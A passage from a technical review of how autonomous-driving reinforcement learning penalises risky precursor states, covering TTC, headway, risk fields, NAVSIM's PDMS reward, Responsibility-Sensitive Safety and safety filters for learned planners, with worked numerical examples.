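where t is a threshold and f is either a constant or 1/TTC, so that the penalty grows as contact approaches. Abouelazm and his two co-authors recommend combining a collision penalty, graded by severity, with a continuous term such as TTC or headway. Headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed. They consider TTC the better of the two, because a short TTC always calls for an immediate response, whereas a short headway or a small distance may be harmless.

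Constant-speed TTC is only one version of the measure. The Criticality Metrics online reference page *Time To Collision (TTC)* defines TTC more generally as the earliest moment at which the predicted distance between two road users is zero, so its value depends on how their motion is predicted. Slides from a project sponsored by NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, list two alternatives to constant speed: both vehicles keep their accelerations, or the other vehicle may suddenly manoeuvre within set limits. Suppose two cars travel 10 metres apart at 25 m/s and the one in front starts to brake at 4 m/s². At that instant, TTC is infinite if both speeds are assumed constant and 2.2 seconds if both accelerations are.

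### Which states each term penalises

The table gives the three simplest measures for four situations. It assumes braking at 8 m/s², as in the earlier examples, and uses the constant-speed version of TTC.

| Situation | Can full braking avert contact? | TTC | Headway | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s towards a stalled lorry | yes, if it starts within 0.25 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 30 m |
| 40 m/s towards a stalled lorry | no | 2.25 s | 2.25 s | 90 m |
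| 5 m/s towards a stalled lorry | yes, if it starts within 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 1.8 s | 9 m |
| 25 m/s behind a lorry at 25 m/s | yes, if it copies the lorry's braking within 0.2 s | infinite | 0.2 s | 5 m |

A time-to-collision (TTC) threshold of 2 seconds rightly penalises the first car. But it also penalises the car approaching the lorry at 5 m/s with plenty of room, and it does not penalise the one at 40 m/s, which is certain to crash. A car with speed v and maximum braking deceleration a can avoid a stationary obstacle only if its TTC is at least v/(2a). A threshold of t seconds therefore leaves the policy t − v/(2a) seconds in which braking can still prevent a collision. For a 2-second threshold and a = 8 m/s², that is 1.7 seconds at 5 m/s, 0.75 seconds at 20 m/s and none above 32 m/s (115 km/h).

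A penalty of 1/TTC, the inverse of time to collision, is smaller for faster cars at the last moment when braking can prevent a collision. At that moment it equals 2a/v, where v is the car's speed and a is its maximum deceleration. If a is 8 m/s², the penalty is 1.6 at 10 m/s but only 0.4 at 40 m/s. Penalising the deceleration needed to stop within the gap d, v²/(2d), avoids this problem because it equals a at that moment whatever the speed. However, the designer has to know how hard the car can brake on that road.

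Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, reject TTC because it tends to "exaggerate crashing risk". It does so in the 5 m/s row, but in the 40 m/s row it understates the risk. Their collision term multiplies e^(−d + d₀), where d is the distance to the other car and d₀ is a constant, by a factor that is large only when the two cars are heading straight at each other. They want the term to respond only when a crash is about to happen and rely on the value function for foresight, so the term is close to a crash-only reward.

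They do penalise one precursor early, and no measure of distance could detect it. To overtake on a two-way road a car has to enter the opposite lane, which may be empty at the time, so TTC is infinite and there is no gap to measure. The danger is in staying there. Liu and colleagues count the time steps x that the car has spent in the lane, up to a cap, and set the risk to

R = 0.1x + 0.9 for x > 1, and 0 otherwise

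They multiply R by 0.4 in the opposite lane and by 0.2 in a cycle lane. The first step in the opposite lane carries no penalty, the second carries a penalty of 0.44 and the eleventh a penalty of 0.8. They argue that no constant penalty would work as well. A large one would stop the car from overtaking, and a small one would be hard to distinguish from errors in the value estimate, so the car wouldn't return to its lane. The policy would then have to learn the danger slowly from rare collisions. The drawback of the counter is that it makes the reward depend on the past as well as the present, so the network needs a record of recent observations to predict it.

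A headway penalty covers the fourth row of the table, in which a car follows a lorry at the same speed, five metres behind. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, subtract 0.5e^(−h) from the reward at every step, where h is the headway in seconds, and add a matching term for the vehicle behind. (Their printed formula lacks the minus sign, which would make the penalty grow with the headway, but their text describes a negative exponential.) A headway of 0.2 seconds is penalised by 0.41 per step, and a headway of one second by 0.18. The penalty for a collision is 20, so without discounting, about 109 steps at a one-second headway add up to the same penalty as a crash.

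Headway does not account for closing speed. At 20 m/s and a gap of 25 metres, the headway is 1.25 seconds whether the lorry ahead is also travelling at 20 m/s or has stalled, but in the second case the car has to brake fully at once. Hu and colleagues' results also show that ranking planners by a risk measure can give a different order from ranking them by crashes. In their emergency tests, a truck cuts in 15 metres ahead, or the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² from 10 metres away. Their trained policy ended with a smaller collision penalty than a rule-based planner but a larger risk penalty, so a ranking by headway alone would have put the rule-based planner first even though it crashed more.

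A risk field gives every point around the car a danger value and adds up the contributions of nearby objects. In Liu (2026), in *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*, each vehicle contributes

exp(−d²/(2σ²)) × (1 + λΔv)

where d is the distance to it, σ sets how far its influence reaches, Δv is the relative speed and λ the weight on that speed. Further terms cover the lane, the road edge and comfort, and the reward subtracts the total at each step besides separate penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The field combines distance and speed smoothly and needs no threshold. But the speed term only scales a bell curve whose width is fixed, so a fast approach from far away still scores close to zero. The paper tests the idea with what it calls a "simulation-style" protocol, which is weak evidence that the field makes driving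 safer.

### A reward built around risk

A year later, the three reviewers followed their own recommendation in *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from an example by Knox and colleagues in which a single obstacle blocks the road. A human driver waits, but a policy that loses reward for every second of delay may earn more reward by driving into the obstacle. Abouelazm and colleagues therefore do not penalise a drive that runs out of time, and they add a term that penalises risk before contact.

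Their reward has a hierarchy of levels, which they adapt from Rulebooks, a method for ranking driving rules by priority. Events that end the drive come first, and on that step they alone count. Otherwise the reward is a sum:

- traffic rules, with −1 for a violation;
- progress, the distance covered as a share of the most the car could cover in one step, and driving risk, both with weight 1;
- driving style, meaning a speed near 4 m/s and a position near the lane centre, with weight 0.25;
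- comfort, with weight 0.0625.

Rulebooks usually rank progress last. Abouelazm and colleagues rank it equally with risk to keep the policy from standing still. In a weighted sum, enough progress can also outweigh a given amount of risk, so the ranking is not strict. The maximum risk penalty and the maximum progress reward are both 1 per step, so they cancel out for a car at top speed in maximum danger until it crashes.

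The collision penalty depends on impact speed:

−50 × (0.5 + 0.5v/v_max)

With a top speed v_max of 6 m/s, the collision penalty is 25 points for contact at a standstill, 37.5 at 3 m/s and 50 at full speed. Like the penalty of Sisask et al., it still favours braking when the crash is unavoidable. The penalty for leaving the road is always 50 points, so hitting another vehicle below top speed is penalised less than leaving the road.

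The risk term treats each nearby road user or obstacle as the centre of an ellipse:

P_risk = [((|d_x| − c_x)/r_x)^Px + ((|d_y| − c_y)/r_y)^Py + 1]^(−4)

The distances d_x and d_y run along and across the road. The constants c_x and c_y are the distances between centres at which the two bodies touch, and r_x and r_y are the desired clearances. The exponents Px and Py are 2 or 4, chosen to give more weight to the gap ahead for a vehicle going the same way and to the gap to the side for an oncoming vehicle or an obstacle. The penalty is 1 at contact and about 0.06 at the full clearance straight ahead. A term has to count as zero where the bodies overlap in that direction, because otherwise the penalty would almost vanish for a car straight ahead, which is the case that matters most. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a collision as inevitable once d_x is below c_x and d_y is below c_y, but vehicles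 that close are already in contact.

They compute the penalty twice and average the results. The first calculation uses fixed clearances of 2 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the side. The second uses clearances that grow with speed, adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a published set of worst-case rules for safe distances. The rules assume that the car accelerates for a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently while the vehicle ahead brakes hard. For a stationary obstacle, this clearance is about 4 metres at 3 m/s and 9.7 metres at 6 m/s. Full braking at 8 m/s² from 6 m/s takes 2.25 metres, so the penalty starts well before the crash becomes unavoidable. By the point where it does, the penalty has reached 0.93 at 3 m/s and 0.81 at 6 m/s. It would be 0.58 at 20 m/s, far above the speeds in the experiment. The speed-dependent clearance therefore corrects much of the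 fault in the 1/TTC penalty, which at the same point is inversely proportional to speed.

For crossing traffic, the speed-dependent part of the penalty uses TTC instead, calculated as if both vehicles were accelerating towards each other. This part equals −log₁₀(TTC/7), limited to the range from 0 to 1. It is 0 at a TTC of 7 seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds, and 1 below 0.7 seconds. If several road users are close, only the riskiest one counts.

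Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies in the CARLA simulator to cross intersections without traffic lights. A network received a front camera image and lidar data, and chose a target speed and a position in the lane. It trained on seven intersections with randomly placed vehicles and obstacles, and the tests used three others. The two baselines used reduced versions of the full reward. The first covered only traffic rules and progress, and the second added driving style and comfort. All three policies trained for the same number of steps.

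| Traffic density | Reward | Collided | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rules and progress | 42.5% | 23.2% | 34.2% |
| 0.5 | plus style and comfort | 35.5% | 0.2% | 64.0% |
| 0.5 | plus risk | 19.6% | 7.3% | 73.1% |
| 0.75 | rules and progress | 55.6% | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| 0.75 | plus style and comfort | 53.9% | 0.1% | 45.5% |
| 0.75 | plus risk | 30.5% | 8.9% | 60.6% |
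| 1.0 | rules and progress | 61.9% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| 1.0 | plus style and comfort | 62.7% | 0.0% | 36.3% |
| 1.0 | plus risk | 38.8% | 12.8% | 48.4% |

The paper reports, as its main result, that collision rates fell by 21 per cent on average. That figure matches the average difference in percentage points from the second baseline (15.9, 23.4 and 23.9 points), so the relative fall is about 42 per cent. The policy's average speed stayed close to the baseline's, slightly higher in light traffic and slightly lower in dense traffic, so the policy didn't reduce collisions by driving very slowly.

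Some drives that avoided a collision left the road instead. The share of drives that left the road rose by 7 to 13 percentage points over the second baseline. Abouelazm and colleagues call this increase a necessary trade-off for keeping safe distances. The risk term reduced collisions and road departures combined by 11.5 percentage points on average, roughly half the headline figure. The best policy still crashed in one in five drives, at an average of 3.5 m/s.

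The comparison shows that, with equal training, this risk term is better than none. It doesn't show that the ellipse is better than a plain TTC or headway penalty, because no baseline used one, and TTC supplies half the risk score for the crossing traffic that makes intersections difficult. No variant removed the fixed or the speed-dependent clearance, so the contribution of each is also unknown. All the policies were weak, and a crash-only policy with far more training, such as the one in CaRL, might have done as well as the policy with the risk term.

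### A benchmark score as a reward

The most widely used risk term in recent work comes from a benchmark. *NAVSIM* (2024) gives a driving model the sensor data up to one recorded moment and asks for a plan for the next four seconds. A simulator then drives that plan, while every other road user follows its recorded path, and computes the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12

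NC, for no at-fault collision, is 0 if the car hits a road user through its own fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise. DAC is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. EP measures progress and C measures comfort. TTC is 1 if the plan passes the time-to-collision check and 0 if it fails, and passing adds as much to the score as making full progress. A faultless plan scores 1, the same plan with a TTC violation scores 7/12, or 0.58, and a plan that causes a collision with another car scores 0. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that the multiplied terms allow no compromise, while the added ones can be traded against each other.

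*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact TTC rule. At every tenth of a second in the plan, the scorer projects the car forward at constant speed and heading in steps of 0.3 seconds. The plan passes if its TTC stays above 0.9 seconds throughout. (*FlowR2A* (2026) describes the window as one second.) A TTC of one second therefore earns the same mark as a TTC of ten, so the earlier objection still applies within the passing range. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about thresholds in general. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of one model's candidate plans tied for the best PDMS, although some steered less smoothly than others.

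In the stalled-lorry example, both networks start 60 metres from the lorry at 20 m/s. The late braker hits it after 3.4 seconds, within the four-second plan, and scores 0. The early braker stops in time and its TTC never falls below 1.1 seconds, so it passes the collision and TTC checks, though it may lose points for comfort. PDMS can distinguish the two networks at 60 metres because it scores their plans. A function of speed and gap could not, because both networks have the same speed and gap at that point.

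If the car instead starts 102 metres from the lorry and plans to hold its speed, it ends the four seconds 22 metres away with a TTC of 1.1 seconds, and passes. It needs 25 metres to stop, so the crash is already unavoidable, but it happens after the four seconds being scored. NAVSIM would probably exclude this scene, because its designers remove scenes as trivial when a car that keeps its speed and heading scores above 0.8.

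A second version of the score, EPDMS, adds multipliers for traffic lights and driving direction, and weighted terms for lane keeping and smoother plans. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), TTC keeps its weight of 5, but the total weight rises from 12 to 16. EPDMS also does not penalise any fault that the recorded human driver committed in the same scene, including a short TTC.

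NAVSIM's designers built PDMS to compare models, but many teams now train on it, usually with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several plans for the same scene and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *FocusDrive* (2026) and *RAF-VLA* (2026) both use GRPO with PDMS as the reward, and *DriveFine* (2026) describes a model that also trains by reinforcement in NAVSIM's simulation. Zhu and colleagues report that the planners ReCogDrive and NoRD also train with PDMS as the reward, while Qwen-Drive changes the weights to 6 for progress, 4 for TTC and 2 for comfort and adds a reward for staying near the recorded path. When they ran the released models, training had raised PDMS from 0.863 to 0.905 for the smaller ReCogDrive, from 0.879 to 0.905 for Qwen-Drive and from 0.738 to 0.846 for NoRD. In *BADAS-3.0* (2026), GRPO raised a single-camera planner's score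 from 0.900 to 0.911.

A higher total can come from fewer collisions, longer TTC or simply more progress, so these gains don't measure safety by themselves. GRPO also makes the threshold matter more. If every plan in a group keeps its TTC above 0.9 seconds, the TTC term is the same for all of them, and which plan the algorithm reinforces depends on progress and comfort. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) tests EPDMS as a reward and notes that any violation of a multiplied term reduces it to zero, which can make the learning signal sparse and training unstable. A plan that clips a car's corner then scores the same as one that drives straight into it, as it would under a flat collision penalty.

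### Why precursor states resist a formula

Better formulas can fix some of these faults, as the speed-dependent clearance does, but whether a state is a precursor also depends on things that none of the formulas contain, such as the road surface. If rain halves a car's maximum deceleration to 4 m/s², the car needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s instead of 25, and the boundary moves from a TTC of 1.25 seconds to 2.5, even though the car's current speed, gap, TTC and headway are unchanged. The reference page from Criticality Metrics warns that a TTC value still has to be interpreted in light of the vehicle's abilities and its surroundings.

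Visibility is harder to include. Suppose a car drives at 14 m/s (50 km/h) past a parked van that hides a pedestrian crossing, and a child steps out 8 metres ahead. The car needs 12 metres to stop, so even with instant braking it hits the child at about 8 m/s. At 10 m/s it would have stopped in time. The dangerous decision was to approach at that speed, and the car made it before there was anyone to measure a distance to. A simulator knows where a hidden child is and could include it in the risk term, but on most drives there is no child, and the term would be zero for the same reckless approach. Liu's risk-field paper lists sensor occlusion and low-friction roads among its target scenarios, but its field has no term for either. In principle, a penalty at contact handles this case better, because if children step out in some training drives, the value of approaching the van fast falls even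 for drives when nobody is there.

When a car travels in a lorry's blind spot, the lorry driver cannot see it and may steer into it. The car's sensors can detect the lorry, but the common risk terms still miss the danger. The two vehicles are side by side at the same speed, so TTC is infinite and there is no headway to measure. Liu and colleagues' direction factor makes the computed risk small for cars side by side, and Abouelazm and colleagues' fixed-clearance penalty is about 0.002 when the vehicles are a metre apart.

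Other people's intentions matter most at junctions, where TTC loses much of its validity, according to the Criticality Metrics page. Until it moves, a car waiting in a side road has the same position and speed whether it is going to pull out or stay where it is. Abouelazm and colleagues deal with this by assuming the worst case, in which crossing vehicles accelerate towards each other. Their term therefore penalises the policy even when the other driver is plainly giving way.

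The last missing quantity is what the policy will do next. PDMS includes this for four seconds by scoring a complete plan. But, like the score in *ReactBench-AD*, it ignores replanning, so it may rate a plan as safe because of braking that the car never carries out.

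## The case for hard constraints

A hard constraint removes the requirement to avoid crashes from the reward. The policy is still rewarded for progress and comfort, but it can only choose plans that meet a safety condition, no matter how much progress another plan would make. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) argues for this design on the grounds that a penalty large enough to make crashes very rare also makes the reward too noisy to learn from.

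### The cost of a large penalty

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a policy that learns to overtake. A drive without an accident earns a total reward R between −1 and 1, depending on whether the car gets past and how smoothly. A drive with an accident earns −r. Accidents with probability p lower the average reward by pr. When pr is far below 1, a reckless policy that completes a few more overtakes can earn a higher average reward than a careful one. They conclude that r must be much larger than 1/p to hold the accident probability to p. The break-even test of Knox and colleagues leads to the same relation, because the tolerated crash rate is inversely proportional to the penalty.

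The variance of the reward is the average of R² minus the square of the average of R. R² equals r² with probability p, so its average is at least pr². The average of R lies between −pr − (1 − p) and −pr + (1 − p), so its square is at most (pr + 1 − p)². Therefore

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

If the penalty r is 10/p, the first term is 100/p and the second is about 121. When p is small, the second term hardly matters, and the variance grows as pr². The table uses this penalty.

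| Accident probability p | Penalty r | Variance, at least about | Standard deviation | Average number of drives per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ | 316,000 | 1 billion |

The differences in reward between good and mediocre overtaking all lie between −1 and 1. A learner would need ten billion drives in the first case and ten trillion in the second to estimate the average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

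A smaller penalty r reduces the variance, but it doesn't make a safer policy easier to recognise. Suppose a change to the policy halves the accident probability p. The average reward rises by pr/2, while the noise in an average over N drives is about r√(p/N). These are equal when N = 4/p, whatever the value of r, so at p = 10⁻⁶ the learner needs about four million drives to detect the improvement. The usual remedy for noisy rewards is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the algorithm would have to estimate the baseline from the same noisy rewards.

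### What simulation can change

The argument assumes that the learner meets accidents only as often as its own driving causes them. An untrained policy crashes often in a simulator, where crashes do no harm, so accidents become scarce only once the policy drives well. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put the human rate at one fatality per million hours of driving and ask for one per billion hours from automated cars. Over Gigaflow's training run of 9,500 years, or about 83 million hours, a policy at the human rate would cause about 83 fatalities, and a policy at the target rate would most likely cause none.

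Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also doubt that simulation can show a new policy is safe. Suppose a simulator closely reproduces one policy's accident rate on the road. An engineer then trains another policy that, with a probability of 10⁻⁸, makes an odd move that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The simulator may not model that confusion, and its accuracy for the old policy would not reveal the omission. They conclude that validating the simulator is as hard as validating the policy. Their concern has some empirical support, since self-play policies crash more among unfamiliar drivers than among copies of themselves.

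Engineers can also use importance sampling, which makes dangerous scenes more frequent than they are on the road and gives each one less weight. If accidents come up 1,000 times as often and each counts a thousandth as much, the variance in the first row of the table falls from 10⁸ to 10⁵. In *Real-time Prediction of Intermediate-Horizon Automotive Collision Risk*, Wulfe, Hartong-Redden and colleagues (2018) used the method to train a network that predicts motorway collisions 10 to 20 seconds ahead. American vehicles have only about two collisions per million miles, too few to train on directly. The team built a statistical model of traffic scenes, shifted it towards risky ones and simulated each scene many times. The simulated data improved predictions on real traffic, but only with a further training step to reduce the mismatch between simulated and real data. Importance sampling can make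 a danger more frequent only if the model already contains it. The simulated drivers crash because they react late or lose attention, so crashes with other causes would stay as rare as before or never occur.

A learned value function also helps by spreading each penalty over earlier and similar states, so the learner doesn't need a separate crash for every gap and speed. Gigaflow's map of low-value zones shows this can work. But if two states' crash probabilities differ by one in a million, the network still needs data on that scale to rank them, unless it can extrapolate from more dangerous states. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the usual value functions assume the next state depends only on the present state and action, which may not hold when other drivers are involved.

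These replies weaken the claim that a policy cannot learn from rare crashes. Gigaflow's cars did learn, at least in their own simulator. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want evidence about a one-in-a-billion event on a real road, and none of the replies provides it.

### Desires and an unlearned planner

Their remedy is to split the policy in two. A neural network chooses what they call "desires", and a planner with no learned parts turns the desires into a trajectory. They illustrate the design with a double merge, where traffic arrives from the left and right and some cars on each side have to cross to the other before the roads separate again. In busy traffic a car can't wait for an empty lane, so it has to negotiate with other drivers.

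The network's desires have three components:

- a target speed;
- a lateral position, in half-lane steps from 1 to 4, where 2.5 means the line between the second and third lanes;
- a label for every other vehicle: give way to it, go ahead of it, or keep clear of its path.

The planner gives every candidate trajectory a cost for departing from these desires. For a vehicle that the network has labelled "give way", the cost is

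[τ(j − i) + 0.5]₊

where i and j are the time steps at which the car and the other vehicle reach the point where their paths cross, τ is the length of a step, 0.1 seconds, and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. If the car arrives half a second or more after the other vehicle, the cost is zero. If it arrives 0.2 seconds after, the cost is 0.3. The planner adds up such costs and picks the cheapest trajectory that also satisfies the hard constraints. No point of the trajectory may be off the road, and none may be close to another vehicle's predicted position at nearly the same time.

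The network can therefore output a goal of pushing in ahead of another car, but the planner carries it out only if a permitted trajectory exists. The reward no longer needs an enormous crash penalty and can be designed for completing the merge smoothly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reduce the noise further by arranging the network's decisions in a graph, from whether to change lane down to the label for each vehicle. A full merge takes about 250 steps, but the network can learn to label vehicles from episodes of 20 to 30 steps.

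They trained the networks to imitate human drivers and then improved them in simulation. One group of cars learned while another served as traffic, and the groups swapped roles over ten rounds. They call the test "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment", and the simulator, planner and driving data were proprietary. They present the results as videos, without crash rates or a comparison with other methods, so the test shows that the design can carry out a difficult manoeuvre but not how safe it is.

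The trajectories in that test also cover only one second, so they can be free of contact even when a crash is already unavoidable, as can a four-second plan in NAVSIM. At the example's speed of 16 m/s, a car braking at 8 m/s² takes two seconds to stop. A constraint on contact alone therefore has to cover at least the next two seconds, or it must also forbid inevitable-collision states.

### Finding the forbidden states

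Bekris, in *Avoiding Inevitable Collision States*, a survey of methods for robots, explains that nobody can compute that set exactly in general, because doing so would mean checking every possible plan of unlimited length. A common shortcut is to check a few escape manoeuvres and forbid a state only if each of them would hit at least one obstacle. Any state that passes is safe because at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision. However, the shortcut can also forbid safe states. For example, a check that considers only braking forbids the state 20 metres from the stalled lorry even on a wide road where the car could swerve.

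When obstacles are stationary, it is usually enough to consider full braking alone. For moving obstacles, Bekris describes "imitating" manoeuvres, in which the robot matches and maintains an obstacle's velocity. In either case, the result can be no more reliable than the prediction of where the obstacles will go.

Other shortcuts permit states they should forbid. Many planners simulate each escape for a limited time and miss a crash that would happen just after the simulation ends. Some compute the forbidden states for each obstacle separately and then combine them. If braking would hit a lorry and swerving would hit a barrier, the car could avoid either obstacle alone, so this method classifies the state as safe. A classifier trained on examples of safe states is fast but can permit unsafe states or forbid safe ones.

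A slow safety check delays the car's reaction to what its sensors have just detected. Bekris suggests using a fast, approximate test to discard most of the unsafe states, then a slow, cautious test on the remaining states.

Reachability analysis considers the car's whole range of braking and steering instead of a list of manoeuvres. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) defines the backward reachable set of a target as the states from which some choice of controls leads to it, and the minimal version as the states from which every choice does. If the target is a collision, the minimal set over a given period contains the states from which a crash within that period is inevitable. The calculation assumes that other drivers may make the worst possible move. This assumption protects the guarantee, but it also forbids states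 that are harmless in ordinary traffic. *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis* (Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues, 2014) applies the idea to several kinds of robot, including a car-like one, but gives an algorithm only for stationary surroundings. Zhao and colleagues say the main obstacle to using such methods in automated driving is the difficulty of scaling them up to complex systems.

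The viability kernel is the set of states from which a system can satisfy its constraints indefinitely, so it describes the same boundary from the safe side. *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* adapts an algorithm for approximating this set because, according to its abstract, most earlier methods were either overly cautious or gave no proper guarantee. When obstacles are moving, the new method achieves safety without a time limit in only two special cases.

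Erring towards caution is sensible when a planner uses the forbidden set to decide where not to go, but dangerous when the car is close to an obstacle and uses the same set to decide whether to stop evading and prepare for impact. A car that wrongly classes a crash as unavoidable may give up an escape that it still has. Zhao and colleagues connect this with a 2021 German law that requires automated vehicles to prioritise human life when some damage is unavoidable.

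### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

RSS, from which Abouelazm and colleagues adapted their speed-dependent clearance, prescribes an escape instead of searching for one. Shalev-Shwartz and his two co-authors developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. They wanted a rule that engineers could prove a car follows, because measuring safety on the road takes too long. Showing that a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours takes on the order of a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and they argue that the count starts again whenever a line of the planning software changes.

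The simplest part of RSS is the distance to keep from a car in front. The worst case it considers has the following steps.

1. The front car, travelling at v_f, brakes at b_max until it stops. It covers v_f²/(2b_max).
2. The rear car, travelling at v_r, takes a response time ρ to react and meanwhile accelerates at a. It covers v_r·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
3. The rear car then brakes at b_min until it stops. It covers (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min).

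The formula assumes that b_min is smaller than b_max. Once the front car is the slower of the two, it therefore stays slower until both have stopped. The gap is smallest either at the start or at the end, so the cars avoid contact if the initial gap exceeds the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during that time, and the braking rates are 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car covers about 10.4 metres while it responds, reaches 21.5 m/s and then needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

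Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call any shorter gap dangerous and prescribe a "proper response" to it. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate at more than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off again while the gap is dangerous.

They prove by induction that a car which always responds in this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car neither brakes harder than b_max nor reverses. The car starts at a safe distance, so the gap must become dangerous before a crash can happen. When the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the proper response to work. The car then either regains a safe distance or stops without contact, and the same argument applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of the same result in KeYmaera X, a theorem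 prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. It also proves that the rule is optimal within its model for driving along a lane.

RSS classes states as dangerous long before a crash is inevitable. In the example of two cars at 20 m/s, the rear car would avoid contact from any gap if it braked at 8 m/s² at the same instant as the front car. If it held its speed for half a second first, it would need a gap of 10 metres, but RSS requires 43 metres. Much of the difference comes from the assumption that the rear car brakes at only 4 m/s². If both cars brake at 8 m/s², the formula gives about 14 metres.

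For the stalled lorry, v_f is zero and the minimum distance is 68 metres. The crash becomes unavoidable at 25 metres, which a car at a steady 20 m/s reaches 2.2 seconds after passing the 68-metre mark. Under RSS, the 60-metre state is dangerous for both the late braker and the early braker, and both must start braking within half a second of passing 68 metres. A car that holds 20 m/s for that half second and then brakes at 4 m/s² stops 8 metres short of the lorry.

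No fixed function of speed and gap can identify the precursor states of a changing policy. RSS solves this problem by testing whether the gap still leaves room for one prescribed response, regardless of what the network would do next, so its boundary stays fixed throughout training. The drawback is that it also restrains a network that would have stopped in time. The formula can also allow for a slippery road if the engineer lowers b_min to what the tyres can achieve there. The values in the example would still protect a car that could brake at only 4 m/s² in the rain.

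### Constraints around learned planners

In the 2016 design, the network outputs preferences and the planner determines how the car drives. In many recent systems, a trained network instead produces a complete action or trajectory, and a safety layer corrects it. The correction can be as simple as removing options. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025), an agent chooses among lane changes after a safety layer has removed those that conflict with the predicted traffic. If no safe option remains, adaptive cruise control takes over. Other safety layers replace unsafe choices. *Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) projects a learned trajectory onto reachable sets. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses safeguards that map every action of the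 policy to a safe one. Its guarantee assumes that the system can keep choosing safe actions from every safe state. A set of permitted states lacks this property if it includes inevitable-collision states.

Much of the work from 2026 concerns diffusion planners, networks that start from a random trajectory and remove the noise step by step until a plausible plan remains. Their plans usually resemble the training data, but nothing in the procedure rules out a collision. *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) corrects the plan at every step, so that the network can adapt to the correction. Its filter changes only the speed, not the steering.

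The filter uses a control barrier function h, here the distance between the two vehicles minus a safety margin. The plan has to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that rises from zero as h does, so the car has to approach more slowly the closer it gets. If α(h) is 0.5h, for example, a car 40 metres outside the safety margin of a stationary obstacle may approach at up to 20 m/s, and a car 10 metres outside it at up to 5 m/s.

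On a set of nuPlan simulator scenarios in which the original planner always collided, the filter reduced the collision rate to 10.29 per cent. It also improved the composite driving score on two standard test sets. The reduction in collisions is large, but a hard constraint suggests there should be none. Collisions may remain partly because the proof assumes the filter can choose any speed at each moment, including zero, whereas a car can only brake as hard as its tyres allow. With α(h) = 0.5h, a car slowing from 20 m/s along the constraint's speed limit must initially brake at 10 m/s². A car that can manage only 8 m/s² breaks the constraint, even though it started 40 metres outside the margin. The filter also relies on predicted paths for the other vehicles and cannot steer round them.

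Other recent results leave similar gaps between what is guaranteed and how the car behaves. *BridgeGuard* (2026) corrects a trained planner's plans without retraining it. The paper acknowledges that its safety guarantee, which covers an idealised continuous-time process, does not directly extend to the learned distance estimates and discrete corrections that the system uses. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) combines safety constraints during training with guidance while the planner runs. It reports 48 per cent fewer zero-score plans on NAVSIM than DiffusionDrive, an earlier diffusion planner, which still leaves just over half as many of these failures.

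A correction can also spoil a good plan. If a network's plans include passing an obstacle on either the left or the right, a filter that stays close to one chosen trajectory may miss an easy escape on the other side. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) therefore proposes a filter that searches for a trajectory that satisfies the constraints and stays as close as possible to the network's whole distribution of plans. This filter must solve a nonlinear optimisation problem at every time step. In *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving*, Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues (2020) point out that the algorithms for such problems may fail to find a solution even when one exists. The car then needs a fallback such as emergency braking, which may itself violate the constraints. Ku and Lyu note that emergency braking can be hazardous in dense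 traffic. The planner that Eiras and colleagues propose, which involves no learning, first solves a simplified version of the problem and uses the result as a starting point, so the full calculation succeeds more often.

### Choosing among the permitted states

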